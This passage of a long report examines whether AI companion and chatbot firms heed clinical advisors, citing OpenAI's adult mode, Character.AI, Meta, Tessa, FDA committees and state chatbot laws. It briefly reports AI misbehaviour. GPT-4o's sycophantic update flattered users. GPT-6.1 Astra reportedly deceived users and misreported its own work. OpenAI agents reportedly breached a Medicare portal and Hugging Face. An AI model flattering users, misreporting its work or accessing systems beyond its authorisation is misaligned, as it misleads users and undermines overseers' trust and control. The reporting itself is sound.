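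The reports on the hold don't support the council's claim much either. Reuters, Business Today, Engadget and the news agency AFP, whose story appeared as Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), all summarise the Financial Times article. They attribute the concerns to employees and investors, and none mentions the council. The Next Web and The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* also include advisors. But both repeat the "sexy suicide coach" remark from the Wall Street Journal's earlier story, so they may have combined that story with the news of the hold.

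The council may still have been decisive. Executives sometimes reject advice in January and accept it in March. OpenAI also had a legal reason not to discuss the council's role, since its own experts had warned it about suicide and it had continued with the plan for two months.

The council may instead have made no difference, and OpenAI would have stopped at the same time without it. If so, the delays should have begun before the members objected, and other people should have raised the same concerns on their own. Both happened. The first delay came in December, and Beiermeister was worried about teenagers before OpenAI dismissed her.

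OpenAI's reason for the hold fits this view less well. In mid-March the company planned to study the long-term effects of adult mode but was still preparing to launch it. By late March it wanted the research first, and said there wasn't yet enough "empirical evidence" about erotic chats and attachment to AI. This closely resembles the council's first argument. OpenAI could have got the idea from its employees, who shared the concern, but the change suggests that the argument about dependence had some influence by then, whoever made it.

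The council was most likely one pressure among several. If so, the company should have given mixed reasons, and other people should have raised the council's objections too. Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* quotes a Financial Times passage describing "growing pushback" over unhealthy attachments and minors' exposure to sexual content, which were the council's two objections. But almost any untidy decision would fit this explanation, and it leaves open whether the council contributed much of the pressure or very little.

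The council may have influenced OpenAI mainly through the leak of its objection to the press. OpenAI heard the objection in January and continued with the plan. In mid-March the phrase "sexy suicide coach" appeared in headlines, and within two weeks the plan was on hold. The phrase was likely to alarm investors who already feared for OpenAI's reputation. The timing fits this explanation, but it fits the closure of Sora equally well. The February report that the council wanted the release reconsidered also had no visible effect, except possibly the early March delay.

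The evidence about the advice itself is unusually good, with independent reporting on what the members recommended, roughly when, and that they all agreed. But it doesn't establish that the advice led to the hold on adult mode, so the case falls short of documented influence. It doesn't count as company attribution either, because OpenAI hasn't said that the council shaped the hold. OpenAI did credit the council on 27 February, only weeks after the members had rejected adult mode, by naming it among the experts helping with the trusted contact feature. The evidence that advisors influenced the tone of an alert to parents is therefore formally better than the evidence that they influenced the hold, the most controversial product decision they are known to have discussed.

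A message from March in which an executive cited the council's view on attachment would change the grade. If executives cited only investors and the stock market listing, the case that the advisors influenced the decision would be much weaker. The lawsuits over users' deaths might eventually make such messages public, though those families are not suing over adult mode.

Johansen, one of the plan's former opponents, now works on product policy at OpenAI. If the company revives the plan, she may be closer to the decision than she was in January.

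## What happened to experts' warnings in other launches and withdrawals?

Technology executives have released products against experts' warnings and, in some cases, later withdrawn the products. Few of these experts were outside clinicians, so the cases are only partly comparable with the council's opposition to adult mode. But court records and one company's account of its own mistake reveal more about how executives weighed the advice.

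| Case | Who raised concerns | What happened | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram's cosmetic-surgery filters, from 2019 | Outside experts and several staff teams | Meta lifted its ban but didn't recommend the filters | Emails and testimony in court |
| Tessa, an eating-disorder chatbot, 2023 | A user who received dieting advice | The charity that offered it took it down | Press interviews |
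| Meta's AI characters, 2024 | Safety and policy staff | Meta released them and paused teenagers' access two years later | Internal messages disclosed in a lawsuit |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Expert testers inside OpenAI | OpenAI released it and withdrew it within days | OpenAI's own review |
| Character.AI's open-ended chat for minors, October 2025 | Regulators, safety experts and parents, according to the company | The company ended it | The company's statements |
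| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's safety staff, after internal tests | OpenAI withheld it | OpenAI's statement to the press |

### Why Character.AI ended open-ended chat for teenagers

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, many of them made by other users. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with the characters by 25 November. The change would affect about two million of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE's *After a death and lawsuits, Character.AI will ban teens* (2025).

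The company said it had acted after considering news reports and "feedback from regulators, safety experts, and parents". In that statement, it didn't name the experts, describe their advice, or mention the families who were suing it.

One of them was the family of Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son Sewell had died by suicide. In written testimony to the Senate six weeks before the announcement, Garcia (2025) said that the company's chatbots had manipulated and sexually groomed him. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reported that two Texas families had also sued over the treatment of children aged 11 and 17. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry also covered Character.AI. California adopted a chatbot law in October, and the day before the announcement two senators proposed a national ban on companion chatbots for minors. A company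 that expected such a ban had good reason to act first and take some credit for doing so.

Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, gave a different explanation. In a Mashable interview republished by CCStartup, he denied that the company was responding to specific safety concerns. He called the change "the right thing to do" because nobody yet knew how long-term chatbot use affects teenagers. He also pointed to OpenAI's admission that long conversations can become unpredictable. This may well have been his sincere view, but it was also the safest thing to say, because admitting that the company knew of a specific danger would have helped the families in court.

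Anand said the company had spent almost seven months building the features that would replace chat for teenagers, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*. The work would have begun around April 2025, before the federal inquiry and the Senate proposal but after Garcia and the Texas families had made their claims. That date doesn't show when the company decided to end the chats, because it was also turning the whole app into a social platform and may have wanted the new features anyway. Earlier protections had already driven away many of its under-18 users, so it had fewer left to lose.

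The lawsuits and the threat of legislation seem enough to explain the decision. Safety experts may have helped persuade the company, but no public record shows an executive acting on an expert's recommendation to make this change. The result is close to what the Jed Foundation has asked of the industry.

### How quickly to take a companion away

Experts gave more specific advice about how to end the chats. Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, supported the ban but worried about the weeks after it. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, she said that teenagers "might feel like their best friend just died", and that some suicidal behaviour had been associated with sudden losses like this. She asked California's health department to warn parents.

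The company did phase the change in, first limiting teenagers to two hours a day and saying it would lower the limit before the cut-off. A spokesperson told KQED that it had consulted experts in teenagers' online safety and had given users lists of other forums and mental health resources. These experts may have suggested the gradual limit, but the spokesperson didn't say so. Expertise in online safety also doesn't necessarily include experience with grief or dependence, Halpern's main concerns.

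Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media thought the time limits were better than a sudden stop but wanted a slower reduction. He also wanted the company to connect distressed teenagers with clinicians or telehealth appointments, and to teach parents how to recognise dependence on a chatbot. Nolan reported that Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, had raised on the day of the announcement the risk of suddenly cutting off dependent users.

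Garcia cited public reports that Character.AI users spend an average of more than two hours a day with its characters. If teenagers were typical, the first limit barely reduced their average daily use, and nearly all of the reduction had to happen in the remaining weeks. The phase-out lasted 27 days, and 11 were left when KQED published Halpern's and Torney's advice.

A slower phase-out also has a drawback, because it keeps teenagers talking to a product that the company has decided they shouldn't use. Neither Halpern nor Torney told KQED how many weeks would be right, and there is probably little research on which to base a number. The case for putting vulnerable users in touch with a clinician is stronger, since that would help whether the phase-out was fast or slow.

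Anand may have considered these risks small. According to Futurism, he had told Wired that a character is "very rarely" a true replacement for any human. Someone who believes that will think four weeks is plenty of time, though people who have seen a teenager grieve for a chatbot will disagree.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits (Fortune, 2026). In October, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). More than 40 state attorneys general then asked the court to protect users' data, including children's chats, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

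On 2 December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Colin Adams, by then the chief executive, says the new owner is committed to upholding its safety standards. But the new owner can lift the ban on open-ended chats for teenagers unless a law or a settlement requires it.

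### Meta's staff and its AI characters

Meta released AI characters, chatbots with their own personalities, in early 2024. Two years later, a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general made public some Meta employees' messages about the characters. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) summarizes them in detail.

In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults have romantic chats with characters who were supposed to be under 18. He wrote that such a product was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the company's global head of safety, agreed. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual conversation could become teenagers' main use of the characters, and asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for?" All three wrote as Meta managers, not clinicians, and Reuters'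 article doesn't mention any outside advisors.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, seems to have accepted part of this advice. In February an employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted to stop adults from using underage characters for romance, and to block explicit conversations for at least the younger teenagers. But according to a summary of a 20 February meeting, he wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed". In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls", and that the generative AI managers had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

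New Mexico argued that Meta, driven by Zuckerberg, had rejected its safety staff's recommendations. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the state of cherry-picking and said that even these documents show Zuckerberg telling staff to keep explicit characters away from younger users. The messages partly support both sides. Zuckerberg appears to have agreed with Sinha on underage characters but to have overruled his staff on parental controls.

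"Apparently" is necessary because Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents the state cited. An employee complaining privately to a colleague had little reason to invent Zuckerberg's decision, but a manager who wanted to end an argument could have exaggerated how firm it was.

The chief executive's agreement with Sinha didn't prevent later problems with Meta's rules and chatbots. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found sexualised underage characters on Meta's platforms, and chatbots that engaged in sexual role play with users of all ages. In August, Reuters reported that Meta's written guidelines allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta called this part of the guidelines a mistake and said it was changing its policies.

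Later that August, a bipartisan group of US senators asked Zuckerberg which people or teams had to approve the policies for minors. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2025), also cited a report that Meta's leaders had found their product managers too cautious and the safer chatbots "boring". A list of the approvers would show whether anyone trained in child development had reviewed the policies.

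In October 2025, Mosseri and Wang (2025) announced in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that parents would be able to turn off one-on-one chats with AI characters. The announcement came 19 months after the employees' messages. The planned control was narrower than their proposal to let parents turn off generative AI, because Meta's general assistant would stay available.

Meta went further on 23 January 2026, before the parental controls were ready, and announced a worldwide pause on teenagers' access to the characters. The announcement came three days before the staff messages became public and shortly before the trial. Meta said it was pausing access because it was building a new version with "an even better experience". It may have wanted to wait until both the new version and the controls were ready, but the timing makes it more likely that Meta was responding to the lawsuit than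 that it had reconsidered what Sinha and Clegg wrote in 2024.

In March a jury in the lawsuit imposed $375 million in penalties, and in August a judge added $567 million and ordered restrictions on AI chatbots, among other measures. According to *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026), the judge set no date for compliance, the measures cover only New Mexico's children, and Meta plans to appeal. Even a court order may therefore take a long time to change the product.

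### Eighteen experts on Instagram's filters

An older dispute at Meta is closer to the case of OpenAI's council because Meta consulted outsiders. Instagram had temporarily banned photo filters that imitate plastic surgery. In 2019 its head, Adam Mosseri, and others discussed whether to lift the ban, according to emails shown at a California trial in February 2026. The plaintiff, who had started using Instagram at nine, said that social media had contributed to her depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance.

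Instagram's policy, communications and well-being teams preferred to keep the ban on the filters while they collected more data on harm to teenage girls, The Jerusalem Post reported. Clegg warned that if Meta lifted the ban, critics would accuse the company, "rightly", of putting growth ahead of responsibility. A panel of 18 experts convened by Meta advised that the filters could harm teenage girls, according to Fortune (2026). The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, told the court that all 18 had raised concerns, Education Week (2026) reported.

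Meta allowed the filters but chose not to recommend them to users. Zuckerberg testified that denying people the tools would have been "paternalistic", KVIA reported. He also said there wasn't enough evidence of harm, and that he set a "high bar" for blocking features that let people express themselves. In a deposition for the New Mexico case, he called the examples he had heard anecdotal and unconvincing, according to Fortune (2026).

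The figure of 18 out of 18 comes from a lawyer's summary and counts experts who raised a concern, which is different from recommending a ban. If a company asks 18 psychologists whether a surgery filter carries any risk for teenage girls, all of them will probably name one, but they might split evenly on whether to forbid it. The trial reports also don't include the experts' professions or the wording of Meta's question, which makes the figure weaker evidence. The preference of Instagram's own well-being team is stronger evidence, because that team was considering the decision itself.

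The experts may also have influenced Meta's compromise, which was to allow the filters but not recommend them. A filter that Instagram doesn't recommend will reach fewer girls than one it promotes. Zuckerberg explained the decision to allow the filters, but the trial reports don't establish why Meta chose not to recommend them.

Zuckerberg and the staff agreed that the evidence was incomplete, but the staff wanted to keep the ban until they had better data, while Zuckerberg wanted better data before he would restrict anyone. His position is easier to defend for adults than for 13-year-olds, whose parents and doctors may want limits even if no study has proved harm. OpenAI also said that it lacked evidence when it paused adult mode in March 2026, but it treated the gap as a reason to wait. An advisor who can only say that the evidence is incomplete may therefore stop a launch at one company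 and have no effect at another.

### The GPT-4o update that felt "slightly off"

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's subsequent review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is unusually frank about how the company overrode a warning.

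Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, asked experts on its staff to talk to the model, and compared the reactions of a small group of users who had the new version with those of people who had the old one. The automated tests looked good, and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the expert testers said that its behaviour felt "slightly off".

These testers knew how OpenAI's models usually behave, but they were not a clinical panel. They had noticed a change in tone and style, though none had explicitly identified sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it in its release process. Managers therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a vague impression. They released the update, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

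In hindsight, the favourable numbers were less convincing than they looked, because the user test mostly repeated a mistake introduced in training and so couldn't serve as an independent check. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it suspects that this weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. If a man tells ChatGPT that he is going to quit his job tonight and confront his boss, and the model calls this brave, he may well give it a thumbs-up. A model trained on such ratings learns to praise people, and people in a short user test then say they like the praise.

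A psychiatrist might have found the fault sooner, because agreeing with everything is clearly dangerous for someone who is becoming manic. But that would have required test conversations with such a person. If the psychiatrist had seen only ordinary requests for recipes and emails, they would probably have noticed no more than the testers did.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the measurements were imperfect and users liked the model. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy and let some users volunteer to try models early. In its review, OpenAI acknowledged that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice and that the company hadn't paid enough attention to this.

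The review is OpenAI's own account, but it deserves more trust than a post thanking advisors, because the company had little to gain by admitting that its testers had noticed a problem before the release. The review includes a warning, the decision not to follow it and the reason for that decision. No public document about OpenAI's expert council includes all three.

### Does a failed test bind a company more than an opinion?

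In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant for ChatGPT and its coding product. The model had failed internal safety and alignment tests, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its own work inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done.

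The reported failures had nothing to do with mental health, and nothing suggests that clinicians were involved. But OpenAI held back an important model in 2026 because its numbers were bad, whereas in 2025 it had released a GPT-4o model with good numbers despite its testers' distrust. In its 2025 review, OpenAI had promised to treat problems including deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, so it may have been keeping that promise.

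A failed test is harder to dismiss than an opinion. A manager can answer an advisor's objection with another expert's view or ask for more research. But to release a model that has missed the company's own standard, someone has to lower the standard or make an exception, and either could look very bad in a later lawsuit. Jain could also cite the tests when explaining the cancellation publicly, whereas no OpenAI executive has cited the council to explain the pause of adult mode.

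But other pressures may have given the tests more influence than usual. One of OpenAI's agents had gained access to an Australian Medicare portal in June, and others had breached the AI company Hugging Face in July. In September, Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development. A few weeks after that, releasing a model that misreports its own work would have been embarrassing. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so its customers already had a new model and the cancellation did the company less harm.

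OpenAI has not always given its mental health tests the same weight in release decisions. The company released GPT-5.1 Instant even though staff knew it did worse on the mental health test than the version it replaced. Clinicians had helped build OpenAI's mental health work, but turning their judgement into a score did not by itself give them the power to block a release.

A bad score therefore seems to stop a release only if the company has a standard for passing and is willing to enforce it. OpenAI said it had such a standard for GPT-6.1 Astra, but it hasn't published one for mental health. Tests also can't catch a problem that nobody thought to test for, as happened with GPT-4o, and then an expert's unease may be the only warning a company gets.

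### Tessa, the chatbot that changed after its trial

Good test results can also go out of date when a company changes the product. This happened to Tessa, a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered to people at risk of an eating disorder. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, and other researchers had developed Tessa and written its replies in advance, so it couldn't generate new ones.

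Fitzsimmons-Craft and her colleagues tested Tessa in a randomised trial with 700 women, published in 2022. Women who used it became less preoccupied with their weight and shape than women on a waiting list did, although the difference was small. This is stronger evidence than exists for clinicians' work on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The trial compared Tessa with no help, so it doesn't isolate the value of the clinicians' expertise, but the clinicians did write the words it tested.

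In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, reported that Tessa had given her weight-loss advice, including counting calories. Such advice can harm someone with an eating disorder. The charity took the chatbot down within days.

Kate Wells reported for NPR in June 2023 that Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had added a question-and-answer feature based on generative AI during an upgrade the year before. The feature let Tessa produce replies that the researchers had not written. The head of Cass said the charity's contract covered the change. The charity's chief executive said nobody had told the charity about the change and that it would never have approved it.

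The clinicians' work could be undone without anyone arguing with them or rejecting their advice, whichever party was right about the contract. The trial's results still held for the scripted chatbot it had tested, but the charity was no longer offering that chatbot by the time Maxwell tried Tessa.

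## What would make clinical advice harder to ignore?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes much of its outside advice on drugs in public, so anyone can compare what the experts recommended with what the agency did. Its advisory committees consist mostly of outside doctors and scientists. Like the advice of OpenAI's council, theirs isn't binding, but the FDA follows it most of the time.

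### How the FDA's committees work

Anyone can nominate members for the FDA's advisory committees, but the FDA chooses them and appoints them for up to four years. Patients, consumers and industry also have representatives. Before a meeting, members report their financial interests to the agency, and a member with a conflict normally stays away. If the FDA still wants that person's expertise, it can grant a waiver, but it has to publish the conflict and its reasons for the waiver.

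Federal law requires the FDA to hold its advisory committee meetings in public, with rare exceptions. Members vote on questions the agency has written, then explain their votes aloud. The explanations are useful because some members struggle to reduce their opinion to a yes or a no, as *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* describes. The FDA posts the transcripts online, along with minutes that record the result of each vote.

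*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's drug advisory committees from 2010 to 2021. Just over half included a vote on whether to approve a new drug.

| Committee's vote on a new drug | One year later | By 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | FDA had approved 127 of 149 (85%) | FDA had approved 142 of 147 (97%) |
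| Against approval | FDA had not approved 58 of 66 (88%) | FDA had not approved 40 of 60 (67%) |

The last column leaves out eight votes, each replaced by a later vote on the same drug. Across all types of decisions, including safety warnings and new uses for old drugs, the FDA's action matched the vote in 262 of 298 cases (88%).

Agreement between the committees and the agency on new drugs was 86% after one year. Chance alone would have produced about 55%, because both usually favoured approval.

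A negative vote often delayed a drug's approval without preventing it. Among drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. New evidence may have arrived in the meantime, but the agency rarely asked the committee to review it. Six drugs got a second hearing after a negative vote, and the FDA approved all six after the committees voted in favour.

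An older study found the FDA more cautious. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covered 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015. The FDA went against the advice 22% of the time, and in those cases it tended to be less willing than its committees to approve a product. The study followed each decision for only one year, which probably explains part of the difference, since many approvals after a negative vote came later.

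High agreement doesn't prove that the committees influenced the FDA's decisions. Daval and colleagues note that members may be predicting what the agency would do anyway, or that the agency may organise a committee to favour the decision it wants. So the public record shows the advice, its date and the decision for hundreds of drugs, but not what the FDA would have done without the advice.

The FDA can also ignore a nearly unanimous committee. In 2021 it approved Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although 10 of the 11 committee members had voted against it, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*. Several members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who told the New York Times that the approval "might be the worst approval decision that the FDA has made". Kesselheim is also one of Daval's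 co-authors, so he has a stake in the subject, though anyone can check their counts against the minutes. The FDA had to defend its decision to people who already knew how the committee had voted.

### Where the comparison with a company panel fails

The FDA follows its advisory committees 88% of the time, but that figure is a poor guide to how often a company would follow its own panel, even if the panel met in public. The FDA doesn't make the drugs it judges, so when a committee votes against one, the manufacturer loses the sales. When OpenAI's council opposed adult mode, OpenAI itself stood to lose revenue by following the advice.

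The products also differ. A drug has clinical trial data and stays chemically the same after approval, so one vote can cover it for years, whereas a chatbot changes every few weeks. Many of the changes that matter to a distressed user are too small to prompt a formal meeting.

The FDA's own reviewers usually decide whether to consult an advisory committee, according to Relias Media's *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees*. In this respect the FDA is no better than a chatbot company, which also decides for itself whether to seek outside advice.

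### Rules that a company could adopt

A chatbot company could bind itself in several ways without waiting for a law, and the most useful would probably be to publish each recommendation with the company's answer. Meta credits its council with "valuable input" on the topic view, and a published list would show what that input was and what Meta declined. Staff would also have to write down a reason for each refusal, which takes more thought than letting a suggestion drop. But the list could reveal unreleased products, and in a lawsuit it would give a family's lawyers a dated record of warnings. Waiting to publish until a product is launched or cancelled would solve only the first problem. Meta accepted a similar rule when it set up its Oversight Board to review its decisions about posts and promised to answer the board's policy recommendations publicly.

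Fixed terms would protect a member who annoys the company. If OpenAI appointed its advisors for three years and could remove them early only for a stated reason, readers wouldn't have to guess why a name had disappeared from the council's page. The company would sometimes have to keep a member who rarely attends or whose knowledge is out of date. The FDA accepts that risk with its terms of up to four years. A single term would work better than a renewable one, because a member who hopes for reappointment still has a reason to please the company.

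An outside body could also choose the members instead of the company. Anthropic has partly done this by letting the International Association for Suicide Prevention gather its advisors. But professional associations have their own interests, such as getting future funding from the company or protecting their members' work from chatbots. Company staff may also confide less in advisors they didn't choose. The FDA appoints its own committees, so it isn't an example of outside selection.

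Disclosing pay is the easiest of these rules to follow. A company would need only one line per member, such as "unpaid", "$20,000 a year" or "holds shares in the company". Members would lose some privacy, and critics might treat a modest fee as proof of corruption. American drug and device makers already have to report payments to doctors to a public database, Open Payments, but the requirement does not normally cover a company that makes only a general chatbot.

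A panel with access to the company's data could challenge staff on facts as well as principles. Daval and colleagues note that FDA meetings sometimes reveal trial results that would otherwise stay confidential. For ChatGPT, the equivalent might be the share of parental alerts that arrived within an hour. Sharing that figure would pose little risk to users' privacy, so the main drawbacks are the staff time required and the chance that an embarrassing number leaks.

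Members could also have a right to speak publicly, so that the public wouldn't have to depend on a leak to learn what they advised, as it did with adult mode. An unlimited right would make staff less open, because few product managers will show a rough idea to eight people who might describe it to a reporter. A narrower right could let members discuss their own advice after the company announces its decision, but not users' data or technical secrets. The FDA's advisors have more freedom, since they give their opinions in public meetings.

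Even good advice may come too late, as it apparently did with adult mode. A required review would make a company wait for its panel's written opinion before launching certain features, such as romantic role play, but the company could still launch against that opinion. Urgent fixes would need an exemption. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, and a required review would have kept that update in use for longer.

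The FDA's experience with required review is discouraging. For each new drug, the agency must either consult an advisory committee before approval or explain in writing why it didn't, according to the consumer group Public Citizen. Yet *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022) reported that the share of newly approved drugs that went to a committee fell from 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021. Meetings are expensive to prepare, and the pandemic may have contributed to the decline. But an agency that faces public criticism for overruling its advisors also has a reason to consult them less often, and a chatbot company would have the same reason if it had to publish its advisors' recommendations.

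### What state laws require

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like answers, can meet a person's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. That definition may well include ChatGPT. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), bars companies from offering such a chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish the details. From July 2027, the company must also report each year how many of these referrals it made, and the state will post the data. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

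SB 243 doesn't require a company to consult a clinician about any of this. The company must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts. It would be sensible to ask a psychologist which methods to use, but engineers could write the whole protocol alone and still comply. The yearly count won't be a good measure of quality either, because it also rises when more people are in trouble.

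An earlier version of the bill would have required regular outside audits and a published summary of the findings, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final text requires neither. CalMatters (2025) reported that a technology industry group began supporting the bill after it was amended, while child safety advocates turned against it because they thought it conceded too much.

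The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (HB 452, 2025), in force since May 2025, gives companies a reason to involve clinicians. It covers chatbots that hold therapist-like conversations, if the supplier presents them as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe that they can. It offers their suppliers an affirmative defence, so a supplier can escape liability by proving that it met certain conditions.

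To use the defence, the supplier must have filed a written policy with the state and followed it. The policy must describe how the supplier involves licensed therapists in development and review. It must also describe tests, before launch and regularly afterwards, to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. The supplier must also put users' mental health and safety ahead of engagement and profit.

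The defence applies only to alleged violations of Utah's rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct in licensed occupations, such as practising without a licence. It wouldn't help a supplier that had sold users' health information or one facing a wrongful-death lawsuit. OpenAI may have little use for the defence because it doesn't offer ChatGPT as therapy.

More states followed in 2026, with twelve enacting companion chatbot laws by the end of June, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). All twelve laws require a crisis protocol, but MultiState's summary mentions no duty to consult clinicians. Some of the details are still clinical, such as Washington's requirement that protocols cover eating disorders, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. That law and a similar one in Oregon take effect in January 2027,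 according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Tennessee has banned AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

California's newest law, SB 1119, requires companies to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot that children can use. The assessment must describe "any child safety organization, expert, or researcher" the company consulted in developing new tests, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The law is officially called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, whose family sued OpenAI. Most of its duties begin in July 2027.

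The word "any" allows a company to consult no one. The section on risk assessments doesn't require the company to publish them, and the law keeps confidential any audit reports that reach the attorney general. So parents may never learn which experts a company consulted or what they advised.

SB 1119 may do more to make clinical advice harder to ignore because it makes some of that advice compulsory. Advisors will no longer have to persuade product managers to adopt the protections it requires. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can use a companion chatbot for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

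Laws are slower and cruder than advice, though. The one-hour default is the same for a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old, and a legislature can't revise it whenever new research appears. Industry groups called an earlier version of the law overly prescriptive and said it would cost startups too much, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the final version.

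### What the FTC has asked companies to disclose

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has demanded much of the information that would show whether companies follow clinical advice. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report*, from September 2025, required companies to provide:

- the job titles, expertise and professional credentials of the people who decide which harms to monitor and set the standards for release, and whether they are employees or outsiders;
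- the safeguards the company considered, whether it adopted them, and why it rejected any;
- the job title and expertise of whoever approved each release;
- how the company decided whether to allow sexual conversations;
- all documents about concerns that employees, agents or contractors had raised about harm.

A complete answer could show that a psychiatrist proposed a safeguard and staff tested it, and could identify who rejected it. Unpaid council members might not count as contractors, but their suggestions should still appear among the rejected safeguards.

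The FTC says it sent the order to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI's parent company and Google's parent, Alphabet, but not Anthropic. The companies had 45 days to reply, so OpenAI's answers probably don't cover the January meeting on adult mode unless it was still working on them then.

The public may see little of this material because the FTC promised to report confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a study of this kind usually ends in a staff report, often with recommendations. The firm says the agency doesn't use the answers for law enforcement, though they can inform later cases.

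In October 2026 the FTC went further and subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios reported (Curi, *Scoop*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), Curi's source said each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The reports don't mention clinical advisors. But the FTC enforces a ban on deceptive business practices, so it might question a company that advertised its experts' guidance while rejecting most of it.

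### Does a legal reward for consulting clinicians improve products?

A company could meet the therapist requirement in Utah's defence cheaply, without acting on the therapist's advice. Suppose a startup pays a licensed therapist for ten hours to read sample conversations. She recommends that the chatbot stop messaging users who have gone quiet, because the messages make them more dependent on it. The startup files a note of the meeting and changes nothing, but it has still involved a licensed therapist in its review. Common Sense Media's tests of therapy apps suggest that this is a realistic worry, since apps that advertised clinical oversight were often no safer than general chatbots.

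The other conditions are harder to satisfy with a token therapist. The startup's policy has to put users' safety ahead of engagement, so a rejected recommendation from the therapist could become evidence that the startup had broken its own policy. The required tests could also expose a dangerous product, whatever the therapist said. But there is no agreed way to measure whether a chatbot is riskier than ordinary therapy, and a supplier that chooses its own measure will probably choose one on which its product does well.

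No one knows whether Utah's law has made any chatbot safer. Still, there is a good argument for rewarding companies in some way for seeking clinical advice, because lawsuits can otherwise penalise them for it. A company that consults a suicide specialist and declines the advice has created evidence against itself, because its files now contain a written warning. A court may also hold a company's ignorance against it if it never consulted a specialist, but that company will have fewer damaging documents to explain.

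It would be better to tie legal protection to what a company does with the clinical advice it receives. To qualify, a company might have to answer each recommendation in writing and pass tests chosen by an independent body. Companies could still appoint panels for show, but doing so would not be enough to protect them legally.

### Why companies want confidentiality and the final decision

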